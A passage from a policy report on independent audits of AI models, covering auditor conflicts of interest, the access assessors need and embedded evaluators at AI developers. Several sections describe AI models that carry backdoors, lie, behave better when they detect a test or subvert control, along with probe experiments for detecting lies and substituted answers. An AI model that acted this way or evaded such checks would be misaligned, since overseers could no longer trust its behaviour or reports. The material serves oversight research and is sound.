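Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within a legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the rechecks were over it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, presumably because such readings attract less attention than very low ones, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range.

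The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better firms signing up. It was also incomplete, since 39% of particulate readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the difference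 in averages. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Because the changes were all introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on each other. A plant can bribe an auditor whose work nobody rechecks, and if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even with rechecks.

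### From factories to AI models

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that firms working under both sets of rules reported differently depending on the terms of the job, even though their staff and expertise were the same. Anyone judging an AI assessment should therefore read the contract as carefully as the assessor's credentials. Under the old system, rotation, recertification and the threat of being struck off did not keep auditors honest when hardly anyone checked their work.

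Gujarat's random assignment of auditors is harder to copy. In the first year, 42 audit firms took part, and any of them could in principle measure the same pollutants. A lottery among AI evaluators might assign specialists in AI deception to assess the risk of biological weapons. The draw would have to be limited to organisations qualified for the task, and there may be only two or three.

Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Particulates have a numerical limit and a standard method, so a large gap between two readings is good evidence that at least one is wrong, but two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to stick to conventional tests, and a team that discovered something new might lose money for it. Rechecks of AI assessments should therefore focus on what a second team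 can verify, such as whether the tests took place as described and whether the transcripts support the scores.

Rechecks also deter less when there are few assessments. If an authority rechecks a random 20% of jobs, an assessor that falsifies $n$ of them gets a recheck on at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.8^n$$

That is 89% for ten jobs but only 36% for two. An AI evaluator may do only two major assessments a year, so an authority would have to recheck most of them to get a similar deterrent.

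Finally, the Gujarat regulator used its power to punish plants. In the year before the study, it had utilities cut off at about 10% of the plants sampled. A developer that expects no penalty has much less reason to respond to an honest report.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. The EU medical devices directive then in force required TÜV Rheinland to examine the implant's design documents, assess PIP's quality system and visit periodically to check that PIP was applying it.

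In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. PIP's auditor, TÜV Rheinland, had missed this for years. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived, so the documents the auditors checked did not match the implants PIP was making.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the EU Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.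 The Court also held that notified bodies are involved in order to protect patients, but that national law determines when a negligent body must compensate them.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because the lower courts had found no warning signs that would have obliged TÜV Rheinland to do more. In 2021, however, an appeal court in Paris found the company negligent in a case brought by other women.

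The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices closed much of the gap. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Governments also had to designate the notified bodies again under stricter rules. These changes led to a shortage of notified bodies, which was part of the reason the EU gave manufacturers more time to comply in 2023.

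An AI developer could quite easily deceive an assessor as PIP did, by giving it one version of a model and customers another, or by switching off a safeguard after the tests. The assessor should check, at a time the developer cannot predict, that the model on sale is the one it tested. The judgment interprets the old medical directive and does not settle what AI assessors owe the public, but it is a good reason to write such checks into the rules or the contract, since a court may not infer them.

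### Boeing's 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs, but it may delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing had a unit of such employees, which it paid and the FAA supervised. They had to verify on the FAA's behalf that the design met safety regulations, which included checking what would happen if a system failed. As the 737 MAX programme progressed, the FAA handed most of the certification work to this unit.

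The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. Late in development, the company gave the software much more power over the tail, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change or reassess the danger. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

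According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transport committee, 39% of the employees doing the delegated work who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 had perceived potential "undue pressure".

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who do delegated safety work, and the manufacturers' managers may not interfere with them. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The law restricts delegating decisions about critical systems until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019, and it began returning part of that work to Boeing in September 2025. Closer supervision takes more government experts and more time, which is why the FAA delegated so much.

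Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a warning about conflicts of interest in delegated audits. Boeing's own employees did the delegated work, so the case is not evidence against outside assessors. It is a stronger warning to a public authority that relies on a developer's own safety team, especially if the authority's experts learn of late changes to a model only when the developer chooses to tell them.

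### Dependence without a fee

An assessor that accepts no money can still depend on the developer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, approves the individual assessors and decides whether they get any access beyond what the contract promises. The two organisations also intend to do a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes it harder to punish an assessor quietly by withholding access.

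Large tests need computing power that few nonprofits could pay for, so it is difficult for evaluators to avoid accepting it free from the developer. This gives the developer influence over the evaluator if the developer can cut off access partway through the assessment, or if the evaluator may spend what is left on its own research. The contract should therefore fix the amount in advance and restrict its use to the assessment.

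The hope of future access is harder to control. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor laws, told Johnson that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This is a politician's account of unnamed evaluators, but their reasoning makes sense, because an organisation that exists to study frontier models may fear losing access more than losing a fee. METR (2026) disclosed that it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it does not charge the company for its work.

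Assessors may also be attracted by jobs with developers. The Forum's standard for independence, AEF-1, includes a question about whether evaluators *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman gives examples of what this question misses. One person who worked on an assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but "No" was still the correct answer on the checklist. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR later contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the earlier job did not appear on the checklist. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

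A developer's competitors can also influence an assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Two American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

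In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under the letter's conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. These are a sensible minimum, but a developer could meet them all and still choose the evaluator, pay it a fixed fee and decide whether to invite it back.

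Working inside a company makes assessors socially dependent on it. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Limiting how long each assessor stays is probably better than keeping assessors out, because an assessor who never enters the building will miss a lot.

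### Remedies and what they cost

Each remedy for these conflicts acts on some part of the temptation to be lenient, and each costs something.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random or public assignment | The developer cannot shop for a lenient assessor or drop a strict one | A poor match of skills; the public authority needs enough expertise to choose well |
| Pooled funding | The assessor's fee does not come from the company it is assessing | Somebody must set the levy and the fees, and may come under pressure from those who pay |
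| Fixed term | The developer cannot dismiss the assessor after a bad report | The developer may be stuck with an incompetent assessor |
| Rotation | Friendships and the hope of repeat business matter less | Each new assessor must learn the company's systems from scratch |
| Ban on consulting for the same client | The assessor has no side income to protect and does not review its own advice | Assessors lose revenue, and developers lose scarce advisers |
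| Spot re-audits | A misleading report is more likely to come to light | Part of the work costs double, and more people see confidential material |
| Liability for negligence | Careless work becomes expensive | Insurance may be unavailable, small organisations may leave, and reports may become defensive |
| Withdrawal of the licence | A dishonest assessor loses all its business | With few assessors, the authority may not dare to use it |

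The threat to withdraw a licence is weak in a field this small. If only four organisations can do a job, everyone knows that removing one would cut capacity by a quarter. An authority therefore also needs milder penalties, such as fines, a compulsory second opinion or a ban on taking new clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. It could revoke accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

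After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of company auditors, but Congress did not adopt it, as Duflo and colleagues recount. For AI, a non-renewable term of about three years seems a reasonable compromise. The assessor has time to learn the systems, the developer cannot dismiss it for a bad report, and neither can bargain over renewal. The rule should allow exceptions for specialities with only one or two competent organisations.

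Large developers could afford pooled funding. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cost a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold $500,000 a year. A public authority could use the money to assign assessors, pay for their computing and commission re-audits. The authority's budget would need to be fixed several years ahead, because otherwise developers could lobby to cut it after an unwelcome report.

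A developer that wants a credible assessment can act before a law requires one. It can draw up a shortlist of qualified organisations and let an insurer or a group of customers choose among them. It can pay the whole fee in advance, as New York's attorney general required for credit ratings in a 2008 agreement with the rating agencies, and guarantee access and computing before work begins. It can also agree not to hire any of the assessors for a year or two afterwards, and pay a second organisation to recheck a random sample of the work. Because the developer still draws up the shortlist, the assessor should publish who else was on it and who made the choice.

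## How much access an assessor needs

A competent, well-paid assessor will still learn little if the developer offers only a chat window. The EU's notified bodies can see the trained model only as a last resort. Illinois entitles auditors to "materials" but doesn't mention staff or models, and the FRONTIER Act would add access to both. How much access an assessor needs depends on the question. An assessor can test whether a hiring tool favours men by sending it a few thousand applications, but that test won't show whether the developer's staff ignored a warning about it.

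### Four kinds of access

The usual classification of access comes from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted it to AI and added the fourth category in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

**Black-box access** lets an assessor send inputs to a system and study the outputs, as a user does. The assessor can measure how often a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent when asked in a particular way, which they would not learn from the developer's published documents.

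**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. An assessor who sees these probabilities can work out how likely the model was to give an answer that it did not give. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the probability is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

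If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a black-box tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An assessor who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate the answer's probability in a single pass, but only for one exact wording of the answer, which the assessor has to think of first.

**White-box access** is full access to a model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the values it computes while answering) and its gradients (which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output). The assessor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to test whether it still has a dangerous ability after safety training. If a model refuses to discuss a weapon, for example, fine-tuning it on a few examples of compliance can reveal whether it is able to provide information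 about that weapon.

**Outside-the-box access** covers material around the model, such as training data, source code, internal test results and staff. An assessor can use it to find out why a model has a fault and whether the developer knew. For example, an engineer may have reported the fault in an email, which an assessor with access only to the weights would not see. Outside-the-box access is independent of the other three kinds, so a company can open its files but refuse access to the model, or the reverse.

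The boundaries between access levels are not settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on an assessor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires white-box access. A contract should therefore list the operations the assessor may perform, not just the access level.

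### Why queries alone fall short

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied mainly on black-box access. Their main objection to this approach is that a chatbot accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Some faults appear only after an odd trigger. A backdoor, for instance, is a hidden behaviour that may appear only in response to one particular phrase. An assessor with access to the model's gradients can search for such triggers systematically, and often finds gibberish-like strings that a human tester would hardly ever type.

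Black-box testers also can't examine a system's parts separately. Many commercial chatbots have filters that check the user's question and the model's answer. If the chatbot refuses a request, the tester doesn't know whether the model or a filter was responsible. The difference matters if someone might steal the model and run it without the filters.

Casper and colleagues also give the example of a model that flatters its users' political views. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. A white-box assessor can check whether the model's activations contain information about the user's politics. If they don't, the model has no basis for flattering either side. This would be stronger evidence than any number of matching answers, although the assessor's method may just have been too weak to find the information.

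Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which benefits from wider access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to black-box audits. They consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets. The two positions are compatible, because access that is enough for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one. But Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. A developer could give the auditor answers from a different system, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

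Later research mostly supports Casper and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which researchers altered models' internals and uncovered dangerous capabilities that ordinary testing had missed. In the same year, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. The successful team had both white-box and outside-the-box access, so the result does not show which was decisive. With so few teams, skill or luck may also explain part of the difference.

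### Access, data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues asked how much each extra piece of access improves an audit, and whether an auditor can make up for missing access with more queries or computing power. They simulated the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that they trained to carry out one audit task.

The researchers varied three resources. The first was access to the model's layers, the successive stages through which a neural network turns an input into an output. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the final output. The next level added the model's numerical confidence in that output, and further levels added the hidden layers one by one, from the output back towards the input. The second resource was the number of queries, and the third was the size of the probe, used as a measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64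 times.

#### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups. The fairness gap is the difference between the model's average predictions for each group:

$$\Delta = \left| \, \overline{f}_{\text{group 1}} - \overline{f}_{\text{group 2}} \, \right|$$

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes) with gaps of different sizes. Each classifier took only five numbers as input. The probe had to estimate the gap using between 4 and 100 queries.

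More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was at least moderately large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing the model's internals by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense, because the gap is a property of the outputs and an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them. If a tool gives yes-or-no answers and an auditor simply compares the averages of two equal groups, the standard error of the estimated gap is at most

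$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of queries. A hundred queries give a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, and 10,000 bring it down to one. An auditor of a hiring tool should therefore bargain for a large allowance of queries before asking for the model's weights.

#### Substituted answers

The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant and the developer wants to hide this from the auditor. The developer could enter a similar applicant whom the model accepts and report that answer instead. Goyal and colleagues simulated this trick with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they replaced the model's response with its response to the most similar input that it put in the opposite class with about the same confidence.

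They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen substituted answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.50 is no better than tossing a coin.

When the probe received only predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare "yes" does not reveal which applicant it belongs to. On average, adding the model's confidence raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, which probably keeps the most information about the input, added 0.05. With all of these, the AUROC still averaged only about 0.69, though the best combinations did better. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the results little.

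A real auditor would find this harder. The researchers trained the probe on about 1,050 models for which they knew which answers were honest, and a developer is unlikely to supply such a collection. The simulated developer also handed over the substituted answer's activations without trying to disguise them. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activations are harder to fake than a single answer, but add that the probe would have to be sophisticated enough to detect the faking.

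#### Lies

For the third task, the researchers used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The researchers ran the probe on the question and the reply but not the instructions.

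| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

One hidden layer was worth slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. A probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035. A developer that wants to protect its model could therefore give an auditor access to a single layer and still help the auditor a great deal.

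Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A law that set one level of access for every model might therefore require more than assessors need for some models and too little for others.

The detectors were also much worse at recognising unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. These included a model denying knowledge when a user admitted to harmful intentions, and a model claiming the opposite of its established description of itself. On a third kind, in which a model changed its usual answer under pressure, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

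Adding more transcripts of the original lie made these results slightly worse on average. The probes may have learned to recognise a model following an instruction to deceive, rather than deception itself. An auditor would probably do better to collect several kinds of lie than thousands of examples of one kind.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, which is compatible with an AUROC of about 0.96. If 10 of a model's 1,000 answers are lies, it will flag 9 lies and 99 honest answers. The detector is useful for choosing which answers to investigate, but a flag alone is weak evidence that the model lied.

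Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together. That seems right, but their estimates of how much of one resource can make up for less of another are too uncertain to write into a law. Two of the tasks used tiny models, and the third used lies that the researchers had mostly instructed the model to tell. The auditors were all neural networks, whereas human auditors also read documents and follow hunches. The charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so a typical audit with the same resources would do worse.

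### What evaluators of frontier models get

In a January 2026 review of public evaluation reports, Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of frontier models often get only black-box access. Some also get the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This helps them distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or holds back.

Time may limit an assessor more than depth of access does. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. With three weeks or less, according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can usually run existing tests but lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Deeper access is of little use on such a schedule,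 because an assessor needs time to build the tools to use it.

The developer may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation, so the evaluators may test a version that differs from the one the public gets. The developer should at least tell them what changed and give them time to repeat the most important tests.

Evaluators also get limited information, which they often can't verify. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A statement like this reveals little confidential information, but the evaluator has to trust the company that makes it. Full internal reports and transcripts would let an evaluator check whether a model scored badly because it lacked the ability or because the developer's test was poor.

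Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make such arrangements easier to compare:

- Black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and models that pose little risk
- Grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors
- White-box access with comprehensive information, for step changes in capability or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation

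They believe these match three standards in the EU Code, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. The Code doesn't make that link itself, so a developer could dispute it.

#### The OpenAI pilots

The most extensive access terms published as of late 2026 are those for OpenAI's first embedded assessments. Transluce has six weeks on site from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It gets access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought. It can also use some of its own tools and read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

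This is a clear improvement on a week of black-box testing. It is also better than the terms for the investigators at OpenAI in August 2026, who could not query the main model involved in the incident they were examining. But the published terms do not mention weights or activations. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that, because Transluce is studying deception, access to one hidden layer should be among its first requests.

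Apollo Research will spend its four months at OpenAI studying four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. No evaluator could answer the first or third question by testing a finished model. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

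### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers worry about losing their model, their trade secrets and the personal data in their training sets. These dangers need different precautions.

A developer can let an assessor use a model's weights without letting the assessor take them away, for example in a secure room on the developer's premises. The weights are valuable, but their size makes them hard to steal over a restricted connection. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, an assessor whose workstation can send out 10 megabytes of notes and results a day would need about 270 years to smuggle out the whole model. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, where the information is at least as sensitive.

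The other way is a remote connection through which the assessor sends instructions to the model and gets back only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because the assessor can run nearly any analysis but cannot copy the weights. Assessors could develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one.

Remote access is difficult to design well. Researchers have used token probabilities to reverse-engineer details of a model's architecture, and some combinations of activations and weights could let an outsider reconstruct parameters. But sharing a small part of the weights is unlikely to do harm. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which the developer can object to a specific request and someone who does not work for the developer rules on the objection.

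Trade secrets are harder to contain, because a valuable training trick may be short enough for an assessor to remember. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of which files an assessor opened all help, but they can't remove what the assessor has learned. The worry is greatest when the same people assess several competing companies. Casper and colleagues reply that developers already recruit one another's researchers, who may know more secrets than any auditor. But a researcher usually works for one developer at a time, whereas an assessor may learn the secrets of several.

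Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes a precaution under discussion that would stop evaluators working inside one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations, it could leave some developers without a qualified assessor. Applying it to individuals would protect most of the companies' secrets with less risk of such a shortage.

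For personal data, an assessor often needs only totals. It could submit a search that counts the training documents about dangerous viruses, for example, without reading anyone's messages. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. The assessor should then be able to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals, particularly if the developer's own model wrote the summaries. Brundage and colleagues would let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

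#### Cryptographic methods

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, could reduce how much the developer and assessor need to trust each other. The developer supplies the model, the assessor supplies the test, and only the agreed result comes out. Neither sees the other's material, so the developer can't train its next model on the test questions.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, could solve much of the problem of substituted answers. The developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its model, then supply a proof with every answer that the model with this fingerprint had computed it from the assessor's input. The assessor could detect a substitution without seeing the model's hidden layers, but would still have to check that customers get the model with the same fingerprint.

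Neither method is ready for routine audits of the largest models. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools must become more efficient at large calculations and easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time. For now, it is more practical to have assessors work in a secure room under a good contract.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company get access that no remote connection can match. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. It also argues that safety depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and that a model may recognise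 a formal test and behave better than usual. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but its first two points are hard to dispute, since a tester who sees only the finished model cannot examine the company's internal use or its procedures.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give evaluators employee-level access. Under Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators from the consultancy Accenture will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

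OpenAI's pilots offer less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That argument is a fair reading of Transluce's terms. But a pilot can reasonably start small, and the larger assessment planned for early 2027 will be a better test of whether OpenAI intends to keep the promise.

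Evaluators may have to give up some freedom to publish in exchange for this access. Amodei had said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. Another source told Reuters that evaluators may need information a company considers secret to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

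Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have no other way to examine those models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version, but the public will learn nothing about the work on internal models. Disputes about access and redactions go to the same committee as a last resort, rather than to an outside arbitrator.

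Close supervision could also reduce what evaluators gain from working inside a company. According to Reuters, one proposal would have the company's employees observe embedded teams as they work. That might prevent leaks, but an engineer is unlikely to admit that a safety test was rushed while a colleague is listening. Evaluators should at least be able to interview staff in private.

Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the evaluator, Accenture, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in those businesses trusting the models.

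Embedded evaluators need more than access to be effective. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims. Evaluators would then have a reason to request particular records, and outsiders could more easily interpret a refusal.

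A developer could also pair its embedded team with an outside team that has less access but full freedom to publish. The outside team could repeat any tests that only require querying the model, and check the embedded team's public claims about released models. If the two teams disagreed, readers would know which findings to examine more closely.

### Matching access to the question

The table gives the least an assessor should accept for some common questions. The numbers of queries and transcripts come from simple statistics and from Goyal and colleagues' experiments. The times are rough judgements, based partly on the EU Code and the length of OpenAI's pilots.

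| Audit question | Minimum access | Data | Computing power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool treat two groups differently? | Black-box | Up to 10,000 test applications for a standard error of one percentage point | An ordinary computer | Days |
| Could the model help with a cyberattack or a weapon? | Black-box, with raw chains of thought and a version that does not refuse | Tasks designed by experts, each repeated many times | Large, especially if the model works on long tasks | At least 20 business days |
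| Does a dangerous ability survive beneath the safety training? | Permission to fine-tune the model | A small set of examples of the behaviour | Enough to train the model further, usually on the developer's servers | At least 20 business days |
| Did this answer come from this input? | Hidden layers, including the first, or a cryptographic proof | About 100 queries per model in small classifiers; unknown for large models | Small for a detector, large for a proof | Days, once the detector or proof system exists |
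| Is the model lying? | One hidden layer | 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts for each kind of lie | Small for the detector, plus enough to run the model on every transcript | Weeks, mostly to collect and label the lies |
| What caused a known fault? | Outside-the-box: training data, code and internal test results | Searchable datasets and records of changes to the model | Moderate | Weeks |
| Does the company keep its safety promises, including for internal models? | Outside-the-box: logs, decision records and private staff interviews, plus the internal models | Records that the assessor selects, covering several months | Small for the records, larger for testing the models | Months |

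## Setting criteria, testing and reporting the result

An assessor with good access still needs criteria for judging the evidence. These can cover how the developer organises its work, whether it kept its promises, or how the system behaves. If a company sells software for ranking job applicants, an auditor of its procedures would ask whether somebody is responsible for testing for bias. An auditor of its promises would check that the company ran its advertised bias test before each release. Neither would necessarily discover that the software ranks women below equally qualified men, because that requires testing the software itself.

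### Procedures, promises and behaviour

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for AI procedures. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The organisation selects controls from an annex and must justify any it leaves out. But the standard sets no maximum error rate and has no list of requests that a chatbot must refuse. The organisation decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies can reach opposite decisions about the same model.

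A certificate may also cover only part of a company, such as one product line. If a certified developer releases a new model the week after the auditor's visit, the certificate stays valid even though the auditor has never seen the model.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a single system can be accurate and still mislead readers about the company. The developer may run a riskier model internally, or relax a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may become dangerous once it has tools and works through a long series of steps. The stored weights may be easy to steal even if the public service is well protected. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole. That suits a government deciding how far to trust a developer, but a hospital choosing a diagnostic program mostly needs to know how the program performs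 on patients like its own.

The assessor should write down the criteria before seeing any results, since anyone with hundreds of scores to choose from can find a flattering one. A usable criterion specifies the behaviour, the situations in which it matters and the pass mark. For example, two testers could check that "no group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's, among applicants like last year's" and agree on the result, even if they disagree about whether it is the right rule. "The tool must be fair" is too vague to test.

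### How far the European standards have got

For high-risk systems in the EU, harmonised standards are supposed to supply many of these criteria. The first, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC link it especially to Article 17 of the AI Act, which sets out providers' quality management duties.

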